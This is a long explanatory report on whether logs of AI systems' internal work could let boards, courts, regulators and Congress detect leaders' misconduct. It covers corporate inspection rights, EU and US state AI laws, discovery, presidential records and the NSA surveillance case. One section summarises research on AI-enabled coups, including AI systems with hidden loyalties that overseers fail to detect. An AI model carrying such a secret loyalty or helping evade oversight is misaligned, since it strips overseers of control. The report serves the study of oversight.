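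| A US federal prosecutor | Records named in a grand jury subpoena or search warrant | During a criminal investigation; a warrant also requires probable cause | A judge can hold the company in contempt, or agents can seize the records under a warrant |

### What directors can ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' rights. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets a director examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. The Court of Chancery, the state's main corporate court, has called this right "essentially unfettered". If management refuses, the director can sue, and the company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper. Directors can usually read the company's legal advice too, though they may lose that access once they are openly in conflict with the company.

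A director who suspected the chief executive of altering the safety results could therefore demand the transcript of session 41, which contains the order. But the director would first need a reason for suspicion, and directors learn most of what they know about the company from management. Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. She said on a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI replied that an outside review had found that product safety concerns did not cause the board's decision.

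Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. This is reasonable, because a part-time director can't check every figure, but it means that if the chief executive deceives a director, the director has usually broken no duty.

Records could make a board less dependent on the chief executive for information. The board could order that software search the company's logs for changes to safety results and send its findings to a committee without going through the chief executive. A majority of directors would have to vote for this. At a company where one shareholder controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, that shareholder can replace directors who ask too many questions.

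### The duty to oversee

In the *Caremark* case of 1996, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. A plaintiff must show bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The *Caremark* opinion described the claim as possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

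Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee a company have had more success since 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and nothing suggested that it had received the results. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had kept the board informed about operations in general. The court let the suit go ahead because the directors had made no effort to monitor food safety, the most important risk for an ice cream company.

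A court might well regard the safety of models as equally central to an AI company. If so, directors who knew that the company logged its AI staff's work but never asked for a report based on the logs could face a claim that they had no real system of oversight. Directors who received a warning about the altered table and ignored it could face the second kind of claim, and a log showing that the warning was delivered would make it hard for them to deny receiving it. But the duty does not specify what a company must log or how long it must keep the logs.

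The consequences for directors are also fairly mild. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the company's directors settled a *Caremark* suit for $237.5 million in 2021. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, because shareholders had brought the suit on the company's behalf, as such cases require. Neither the victims' families nor a regulator could have enforced the directors' duty.

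### What shareholders can inspect

Shareholders usually need internal documents for a *Caremark* suit to have much chance of success. They can ask for some under section 220, although their rights are narrower than a director's. *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025), by Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, describes how Delaware courts had gradually extended those rights from board minutes to emails and text messages. Shareholders who wanted to investigate wrongdoing needed only a "credible basis" to suspect it. Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025) explains that a 2019 ruling against the software company Palantir allowed shareholders to see emails only if formal documents were not enough for their purpose.

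On March 25, 2025, Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect company records. The new rules also cover demands shareholders had made since February 17, when legislators introduced the bill, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025). Shareholders can now normally inspect only the documents on a list, which includes board minutes, materials prepared for board meetings and annual financial statements. They must also describe the records they want "with reasonable particularity" and show that the records are specifically related to their purpose, according to Mondaq's *Delaware's New DGCL Section 220 Amendments*.

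The transcript of an AI session is not on the list. If management gave the transcript to the board, it would become board material that shareholders could request. The amendment therefore gives executives another reason to show directors a summary instead of the original.

Shareholders can still ask the Court of Chancery for specific records outside the list. According to Mondaq's *Dexit Strategy*, they must, among other things, show a "compelling need" and provide clear and convincing evidence that the records are "necessary and essential" to their purpose. This would be very difficult for shareholders who did not know session 41 existed.

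*Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) concludes that Section 220 remains useful and that companies with thorough board records will benefit most from the new limits. If a company lacks proper minutes, the court can order it to produce other records instead. Companies can also leave Delaware, as Tesla did when it moved to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law excludes most emails and text messages from shareholder inspection.

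### European rules on logs

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep any of these logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets a similar rule for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. National authorities can demand the logs from a provider, and a company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

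The duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what an organization uses it for. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, as does software that assigns work to employees based on their behavior. Software that edits a table of safety results probably doesn't, no matter how capable its model is. The category could cover less of a company's work as automation spreads, because the rules on managing workers protect human workers. An AI system that assigns tasks to other AI systems would normally fall outside those rules.

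The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short to catch leaders. ACFE found that frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection. If detection times followed an exponential curve with that median, only about 17% of such frauds would be detected within six months of starting (1 − 2^(−6/23) ≈ 0.17). In the other cases, a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the earliest ones before the fraud was detected, possibly including the original order.

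The act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents and information from the developer, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

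These are strong powers, but they concern models that a developer puts on the European market. According to the act's introductory text, a model does not count as being on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that sells one model and keeps a more capable one for its own work might therefore owe the Commission little information about the second. Kwon and Casper warned about this kind of gap.

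Even where the Commission has power over a model, the act does not require the developer to keep a general record of the model's work inside the company. The Commission can request existing transcripts relevant to whether the developer has complied, but it cannot recover any that the developer has lawfully deleted.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what happens inside AI companies. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models and from a model that evades human control. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They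 have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

These summaries give the state the company's conclusions but no right to read the transcripts behind them, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A company that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted version for five years, but that rule covers the framework and reports, not records of the AI staff's daily work.

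SB 53 does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the invented company's tests had measured that kind of risk, sending the regulator the 4.2% figure could have broken this rule, and the attorney general could have sued for up to $1 million per violation.

The law's rules on internal reporting may help more. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously and must pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. The engineer on the testing team could therefore report to the board without the chief executive seeing the report first, and the board could then use its own broad rights to demand the transcript.

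New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Neither state requires a developer to log the work its AI does internally or to keep transcripts for a set period. Legislators could require this, just as American law already requires financial firms to keep business messages.

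### Getting records through a lawsuit

Outsiders who sue a company can obtain far more than shareholders can under section 220. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand any relevant information that is not privileged, if the demand is proportionate to the case. Transcripts of AI work count as electronically stored information, like emails. If a company refuses to produce them, the judge can order it to. If it disobeys, the judge can treat disputed facts as proven or enter judgment against it.

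A federal complaint must contain enough specific facts to make the claim plausible, or a judge will dismiss it. In securities fraud suits, the law generally suspends discovery until the judge has decided whether the complaint is sufficient. An investor who knew only that the invented company had reported a 4.2% failure rate would have no facts to support a fraud claim. The investor would need the engineer's two versions of the table, or similar evidence, before a court would order the company to hand over the transcripts.

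The parties also learn more from discovery than the public does. Judges often approve protective orders that keep trade secrets confidential, and a company that settles early may never have to show its records to anyone outside the lawsuit.

Transcripts have one legal advantage over witnesses. A chief executive can invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination and refuse to testify. A corporation has no such protection, and the Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that the person in charge of its records cannot withhold them by claiming personal protection. If an order that the executive would once have given a manager aloud is now text in a company log, prosecutors can get it even if everyone who knows about it refuses to testify.

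### When a company must stop deleting

A company can usually delete old records until it reasonably expects a lawsuit or investigation to which they would be relevant. From then on it must preserve them. If it fails to, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since 2015, limits what a judge can do about lost electronic records. The judge has to work through several questions:

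1. Should the company have preserved the record for the lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the record because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Can the other side get the same information elsewhere? If so, the rule provides no remedy.
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, but nothing stronger than that requires.
5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavorable, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the company.

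Suppose the chief executive gives the order on March 1 and transcripts expire after 30 days. If the engineer goes to the regulator on June 1 and nobody had reason to expect trouble earlier, the transcript is already gone and the company has broken no duty to preserve it. If she complains to the legal department on March 20, the company arguably has to stop the deletion at once, and a judge could punish it for letting the transcript expire on March 31. The rule concerns records that a company has lost, so it helps little with sessions that the company never logged.

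Proving intent is difficult when deletion is automatic. In Epic's case against Google, Judge Donato had employees' messages and testimony as evidence. If an administrator leaves a 30-day deletion setting in place, the company can say that somebody forgot to change it, and forgetting does not satisfy the fifth test.

Criminal law is harsher. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a new obstruction offense in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not begun. Chief executives are personally liable, and a dominant company can't spare them prison by paying a fine, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive intended.

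### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs. The order arose from a copyright suit that *The New York Times* filed in December 2023. Other news organizations later brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting conversations at users' request and under its normal policies.

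OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users, many of whom had no connection with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not cover business customers on the Enterprise plan or those with zero data retention.

The parties agreed to end the arrangement that autumn, and OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on September 26, 2025. The company still had to keep what it had already saved and to preserve some conversations from accounts the news organizations had identified.

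Judge Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the claims. Judge Stein upheld the order for the full sample in January 2026, accepting that removing names and limiting who could read the conversations gave users enough protection. The ruling is relevant to selective keeping because a company that runs the search decides which transcripts its opponent doesn't see.

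The case shows that courts can demand AI transcripts on a very large scale. But the preservation order came more than 16 months after the first lawsuit, and no order could recover what OpenAI had already deleted. The plaintiffs knew what to look for because they could use ChatGPT themselves and recognize their own articles in its output. Outsiders can't test a model this way if it works only inside the company.

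### Privilege and conversations with AI

A company may be able to withhold even a transcript it has preserved. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. A related rule protects work product, the material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so if an AI system changed a figure from 8% to 4.2%, telling a lawyer about it does not make the change itself secret.

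In February 2026, judges reached different results on whether conversations with AI were protected from disclosure. Judge Rakoff, in the criminal case described earlier, denied protection to a defendant who had used a consumer AI tool on his own initiative. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a plaintiff who was representing herself and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. He treated the material as work product and reasoned that ChatGPT was a tool, so using it did not amount to showing the material to an opponent. The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on why someone used the AI and whether a lawyer had asked for the work.

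On this reasoning, a company could probably protect transcripts in which its lawyers directed AI staff to prepare for a lawsuit. Its claim to privilege over Session 41 would be weak, even if a lawyer's name appeared on the session, because the chief executive was asking for a lower failure rate, not for legal advice. Courts also deny privilege to a client who uses a lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud. But the opponent first has to persuade a judge to question the claim of privilege, and needs some evidence of the fraud to do so.

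Shareholders can also sometimes overcome a valid privilege. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court let Wal-Mart shareholders see privileged documents about alleged bribery in Mexico because they had shown good cause and could not get the information elsewhere. They sued under section 220, which the legislature has since narrowed.

### What federal prosecutors now ask

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging companies' compliance programs, meaning their systems for preventing and detecting crime. The guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies have used for AI since a presidential order in September. Robinson points out that, despite the name, the definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools.

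Attorney General Todd Blanche's memorandum directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned about and did, as well as what the AI did. Its suggested questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. A company would do badly on the first question if it could produce the record of one agent session but not of the session that started it, or if the only people who could read its logs worked for the chief executive.

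The Justice Department's memorandum creates no new duty to keep records. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memorandum as not requiring any particular "recordkeeping procedure" and reports that the department does not want to be a "general regulator" of AI. The department may revise the guidance as the technology changes.

Records affect how prosecutors treat a company they are already investigating. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which the new guidance supplements, lists the quality of a compliance program among the factors prosecutors consider when deciding whether to bring charges and when negotiating a plea. Under the new guidance, a good program can earn credit even if it failed to prevent a crime, and a company has a stronger case if it detects misconduct early, repairs the damage and reports itself.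 Permissions built into the software and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough by themselves.

This policy gives an honest board that discovers a manager's fraud good reason to want complete logs. A chief executive who committed the fraud has much less reason to want them, since reporting the company would mean reporting himself. He might rather let the company lose credit for poor records than give prosecutors the 9:03 order.

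Poor records also do not prove a crime. According to Robinson, the memorandum states that using AI "does not change the elements of an offense" and that a system's unexpected behavior does not create criminal liability on its own. Under most laws, deficient controls do not by themselves establish that anyone had a guilty state of mind. If session 41 had disappeared, prosecutors could hold that against the company when deciding how leniently to treat it, but they would still need other evidence that the chief executive had ordered the false result.

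Prosecutors with probable cause can obtain a warrant and take the records themselves instead of relying on the company to choose them, but a recent ruling by Judge P. Kevin Castel limits what they may keep. Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026) describes the case against Daniel Chu, former chief executive of the failed car lender Tricolor. Agents had searched his messages by keyword and kept entire threads when only a small part was relevant, including years-old messages and exchanges with his family. Castel excluded some threads but accepted that agents may keep extra messages for context.

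That limit could matter for AI transcripts, because a single session may run to millions of words and mix several people's work. An investigator would have good grounds to keep session 41 along with session 42, since one started the other, but would find it harder to justify keeping a year of the chief executive's conversations just because one of them mentioned the table. Links between sessions therefore help investigators explain to a judge why they need a particular transcript.

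Prosecutors may also need to consult Washington before they act. The guidance came from the department's Super Intelligence Task Force, created in October 2026. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case and before they seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It also recommends which cases deserve priority and takes over the work of an earlier department group formed to challenge state AI laws. Its purposes include protecting America's lead in AI as well as punishing misuse. Coordination can prevent two offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways, but it also gives a few senior officials early notice of any case against a company whose success the government considers a national interest.

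## When the organization is a government or stronger than its overseers

Even if the regulator obtains the transcript of session 41 and can prove that the chief executive ordered the false safety result, it still has to decide whether to punish a company that much of the country may depend on.

Governments have already had trouble holding large banks accountable. In 2012 HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American business. It paid about $1.9 billion, but the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the bank if it reformed, and charged none of its executives. In 2016 the Republican staff of a House committee reported that the department's leaders had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute after British officials warned that doing so could damage the financial system. Better records would have changed little,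 because the bank had already admitted the facts.

A dominant AI company could be even harder to punish. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that AI had over 3.4 million users across the federal government in May 2026, partly because of government-wide deals with suppliers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An agency with several suppliers can switch if it has a dispute with one. If one company became much better than the rest, a regulator might depend on that company for its staff's daily tools and for experts who could explain the transcripts. Blocking a model could also disrupt hospitals or help a foreign rival catch up. Elected officials would have to answer to voters who use the company's products every day and have never heard of the altered table.

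An organization's dominance over its regulator limits how much even perfect records can deter improper orders. In a hypothetical case, evidence of an executive's improper order has a 50% chance of reaching the regulator, which punishes 80% of the violations it can prove. The executive therefore faces a 40% risk of punishment. If the regulator becomes so dependent on the company that it punishes only 10%, the risk falls to 5%. Records that exposed every improper order would then raise it only to 10%.

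Records can make punishment less disruptive, though. If a transcript shows who gave the order, prosecutors can charge that person and leave the company's services running. If that person is the chief executive, this works best when the company can manage without them.

### When clear evidence unites a leader's opponents

Overseers may also be stronger together than separately. Forethought argues that takeovers typically require secrecy because too many people would oppose them if they knew. A similar argument applies to lesser abuses. Suppose ten legislators would each vote to restrict the company only if they expected at least seven others to do so. All ten might privately believe a whistleblower but fail to act because each doubts that the others believe the story. If an expert verifies the transcript at a public hearing, each legislator knows that the others have seen the proof too.

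When one regulator reads a transcript in confidence, the secrecy terms that protect the company's trade secrets also make it harder for its opponents to act together. Showing the evidence to several overseers at once would be a reasonable compromise.

President Richard Nixon's White House tapes support the argument about unity but are evidence against the idea that recording deters leaders. He had the recording system installed in 1971, and it was running on June 23, 1972, when he approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation of the Watergate break-in. He regarded the tapes as his own property and probably expected to choose who heard them.

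The public learned about the tapes in July 1973, when Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide, told a Senate committee about them. The special prosecutor demanded the tapes, and Nixon had him fired that October. In July 1974, the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand them over, and he released the June 23 conversation on August 5. All ten Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee who had voted against impeachment then said they would support it, and Nixon resigned on August 9.

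The recording turned Nixon's defenders against him, but only after a human witness had revealed that it existed and a court had forced him to produce it. He could have burned the tapes before anyone demanded them, and other leaders can learn from his mistake and destroy their records early.

### AI staff loyal to a few leaders

Nixon also needed other people to carry out his orders, and some of them refused. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that leaders might replace such people with AI systems loyal to one person or a small group. That would require AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025. With no workers left to report a plot, transcripts of the AI systems' work might be the only evidence of it.

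In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company trains a system to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Managers reject further ethical limits because such limits would reduce productivity. The system then follows unethical but legal instructions, including some that could later enable a coup. Such a system would presumably also obey an order to exempt the chief executive's account from logging, unless the law required those logs. A legal duty to keep logs could therefore restrain AI systems trained to obey the law, as well as the company's managers.

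Davidson and his co-authors also worry that leaders could give AI systems secret loyalties, which overseers with much weaker technology might fail to detect. Overseers might have every transcript and still miss the plot. A powerful leader could also remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as government oversight, and they recommend security measures that work even against senior executives. A log held by an outsider would fit that advice.

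Timing matters more with a coup than with ordinary fraud. A regulator can still fine a company two years after it alters a table, but after a successful coup there may be no independent court to hear the evidence.

### A government's control over its own records

A government has powers over records that even a dominant company lacks. It can classify a transcript, which makes leaking the transcript a crime for an official. It can also dispute the laws that require it to keep records, and it controls most of the prosecutors who might enforce those laws.

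American presidents treated their papers as private property until the dispute over Nixon's records led Congress to pass the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made presidential records public property. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion calling the act unconstitutional. The next day the White House counsel gave staff a replacement policy, described in *White House tells court it's preserving presidential records* (Sneed, 2026). Staff were to keep material about their work, but text messages only in certain cases, such as when a message was the sole record of a decision. The policy did not address the president's own records.

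Federal judge John Bates ruled in May that White House staff must preserve their official records, including messages sent through unofficial services, but he put no restrictions directly on the president (Polantz and Sneed, 2026, *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies*). The government appealed, and it argues that keeping all these records is a burden and might stop advisers from speaking honestly to the president (KJZZ, 2026, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*). At a hearing on October 16, appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his documents ended (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

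The dispute already concerns AI. *TIME* reported that President Trump had asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. The following month, Trump ordered the operation. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* describes an October 2026 letter in which Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia told Trump that such prompts and answers were presidential records. They asked whether the White House kept these records, including those on commercial platforms outside its systems, and requested a briefing by November 11. As leaders of the minority on their committees, they couldn't issue subpoenas by themselves.

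Even when Congress orders the release of records, the government can delay it. IBTimes UK's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Trump DOJ's Bid to Halt Epstein Files Review* (2026) reports that a November 2025 law gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The department released about 3.5 million pages by the end of January but did not review the documents in foreign languages. In June a judge ordered it to begin that review, and in late October the department was still asking an appeals court for a pause, which the court refused. The courts did rule against the government, but only after a journalist sued, and the first order came about seven months after the law.

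The president can also claim a privilege of his own. In November 2026 the Justice Department refused to publish its legal analysis of whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar, citing the confidentiality of advice to the president among other grounds. According to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*, courts have treated this privilege as harder to overcome than others. A White House official called the refusal standard procedure. Presidents need confidential advice, but a future president might claim the same protection for transcripts of AI advisers.

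Even an accurate transcript might not lead to a conviction. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity for acts within his core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts. Prosecutors also can't use private White House records about an immune act to prove a different crime. Congress could still impeach a president based on such a transcript, but removing him takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

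### When a federal employee's prompt counts as a record

Most of the government's AI staff would work in ordinary agencies, which follow the Federal Records Act. The Act requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, and to get approval before destroying a record. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, advises agencies that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends largely on what the agency does with it afterwards.

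| Material | Likely status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| A prompt that an employee saves in an agency system and sends to colleagues | A record |
| A chatbot's answer to a research question that nobody ever uses | Not a record |
| An answer that stays only on the AI company's servers | Not necessarily a record, because the agency may not have "received" it |
| A log of all employees' AI use that the agency merely keeps | Not a record for that reason alone |
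| The part of that log that the agency extracts to investigate an employee | A record |

An investigation can turn a log into a record, but agency leaders who don't want an investigation may be free to delete the log without anyone's approval. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their interactions with AI.

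Even material that counts as a record may not last long. A record is "transitory" if an agency needs it for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial reasons, and the agency can destroy it as soon as it is no longer needed. A record used to create another is "intermediary", and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists. Suppose the head of an agency orders AI staff to lower the failure rate stated in a federal safety report. The order guided official business, so it should count as a record if the agency's system saved it. But the agency head could call it intermediary and delete it when the report was finished.

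That would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance, under which agencies should document substantive decisions, even those reached orally, and make proper scrutiny by Congress possible. But each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record. The guidance also mainly covers people who use chatbots for tasks such as research, drafting and summarizing meetings. It offers little help to an agency whose AI systems give one another orders, though the National Archives may issue more advice as uses change.

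Agencies may soon need that advice. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) criticizes a reported Department of Transportation plan to have Google's Gemini do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, with people mostly monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". Courts would still review a final regulation and its published reasons, but they might never see an instruction telling Gemini which conclusion to reach if the agency had deleted it with the early drafts.

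The public can request AI chats from an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act covers only chats that the agency created or obtained and still controls when the request arrives. According to National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?*, the act generally doesn't require an agency to retrieve material that only a private company holds. No federal appeals court had ruled directly on ChatGPT histories when the article appeared.

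State laws differ on whether outsiders can read officials' conversations with AI. Pennsylvania's open-records office largely upheld the governor's refusal to release employees' ChatGPT logs, partly because the logs were working papers. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that a journalist in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations and found that many documents written with AI lacked the label that state guidelines require. The journalist could discover these violations because the law let outsiders read the logs.

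### What logs and a leak revealed about the NSA

The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records shows how logs can work when both the agency and its overseer operate in secret. From May 2006, the NSA received bulk records of who called whom, but not what they said. A secret court allowed analysts to search for a number only if they had a reasonable suspicion, based on facts they could state, that it was linked to terrorism. Whenever the agency asked the court to renew the program, it had to describe how it was following the rules.

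Those descriptions were false for more than two years, according to a March 2009 order of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009). Every day, the NSA compared new phone records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts. It told the court that every number on the list had met the standard or had a direct link to one that did. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%, had been approved.

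The NSA blamed a misunderstanding. One of its lawyers had drafted the first description in 2006 and asked colleagues to check its accuracy, but nobody corrected it. The agency said no single person fully understood the system's technical design. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that one of the agency's explanations "strains credulity". Still, the published evidence looks more like carelessness than a plot by the agency's leaders, who might have hidden a plot more carefully.

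Logs were useful once officials examined them. From them, the NSA found that 31 analysts had searched with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers over five days in April 2008, without realizing which data they were searching. Lawfare reports that an audit of all queries since November 2008 showed three analysts had used another 14 unapproved numbers. But the NSA did the counting and reported the results to the court. The court wrote that, given the program's scale, it had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor the program.

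Walton concluded that the privacy safeguards had "never functioned effectively". But he let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly called it vital to national security, according to Courthouse News. He required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search, except when someone's life was in immediate danger. The court lifted that restriction in September 2009. So the overseer acted on what it learned, but it was unwilling to stop the program, and the public knew nothing about the dispute.

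At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not do so "wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was untrue, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. In June, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, including a court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day.

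The query logs could not have had this effect. They could show whether analysts had followed the program's rules, but most Americans objected to the court-approved program itself, or at least wanted to debate whether it should exist. The leak also gave people grounds to sue. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now show that the government had collected its records.

The older records became more useful once the public knew about the program. ABA Journal's *NSA 'systematically violated' safeguards for phone surveillance program, declassified opinion says* reports that the government released Walton's order in September 2013 in response to a lawsuit. Critics could then answer officials who claimed the program was under strict control by citing a judge's findings, which were based on the agency's own admissions.

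A federal privacy board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorized the program. The next month, Congress ended it and left the records with the phone companies. Congress also provided for independent experts to argue before the surveillance court in important cases, and required the government to consider declassifying the court's major opinions.

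Compliance problems continued under the new system. In 2018 the NSA announced it was deleting all the call records it had obtained since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. The Justice Department charged Snowden with espionage but charged nobody over the false descriptions given to the court.

### Forethought's proposals for governments

The NSA's history supports parts of Forethought's plan for overseeing AI in the US government and suggests how to strengthen it. The plan would log all government use of AI and designate the logs as federal records. This would close the gap in the National Archives' guidance, because a log would be a record even if nobody investigated. Congress would also need to set a minimum retention period, or agencies might classify the logs as transitory and delete them within months.

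The NSA's false reports are a good reason to send Congress or a court the automatic flags that Forethought wants, along with the logs behind them, instead of an agency's description of them. Congress or the court would need its own technical staff, since even the NSA had trouble understanding its own system.

A further proposal would strengthen the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, so that it could examine the use of AI in national security. The GAO has long had disputes with intelligence agencies over access, so more auditors would help only if they had a clear right to see the records. Forethought also proposes making it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress, so that a future Snowden could go to a committee before going to a newspaper. Wyden's silence shows that the committee would need a way to publish what it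 learned.

Government contracts often require the AI company to retain no data, so it can't easily notice abuse. Much of the most dangerous work is secret, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to oversee it. Forethought concedes that some rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, which it considers a real drawback when foreign rivals are competing. It prefers safeguards that give up little capability.

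It is nevertheless fairly optimistic about Congress, which has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year and can attach oversight rules to them. A scandal can also give Congress a chance to strengthen oversight, as when a Senate investigation of intelligence abuses in the 1970s led to the law that created the surveillance court. Congress has more reason to use such chances when the president's opponents control it. CBS News reports that Democrats in Congress already plan to investigate the Qatari jet when they take power in January 2027.

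Even if a president signed such a law, a later administration could call it unconstitutional, as Trump's did with the Presidential Records Act. Congress could reduce its dependence on the Justice Department by refusing to pay for any AI system that does not send its logs to an outside body as it works. Officials who spent the money anyway would break a separate law, and the AI company would risk not being paid. But if the government already relied on the system to defend the country, legislators might be as reluctant to cut off its funding as Walton was to stop the phone program.
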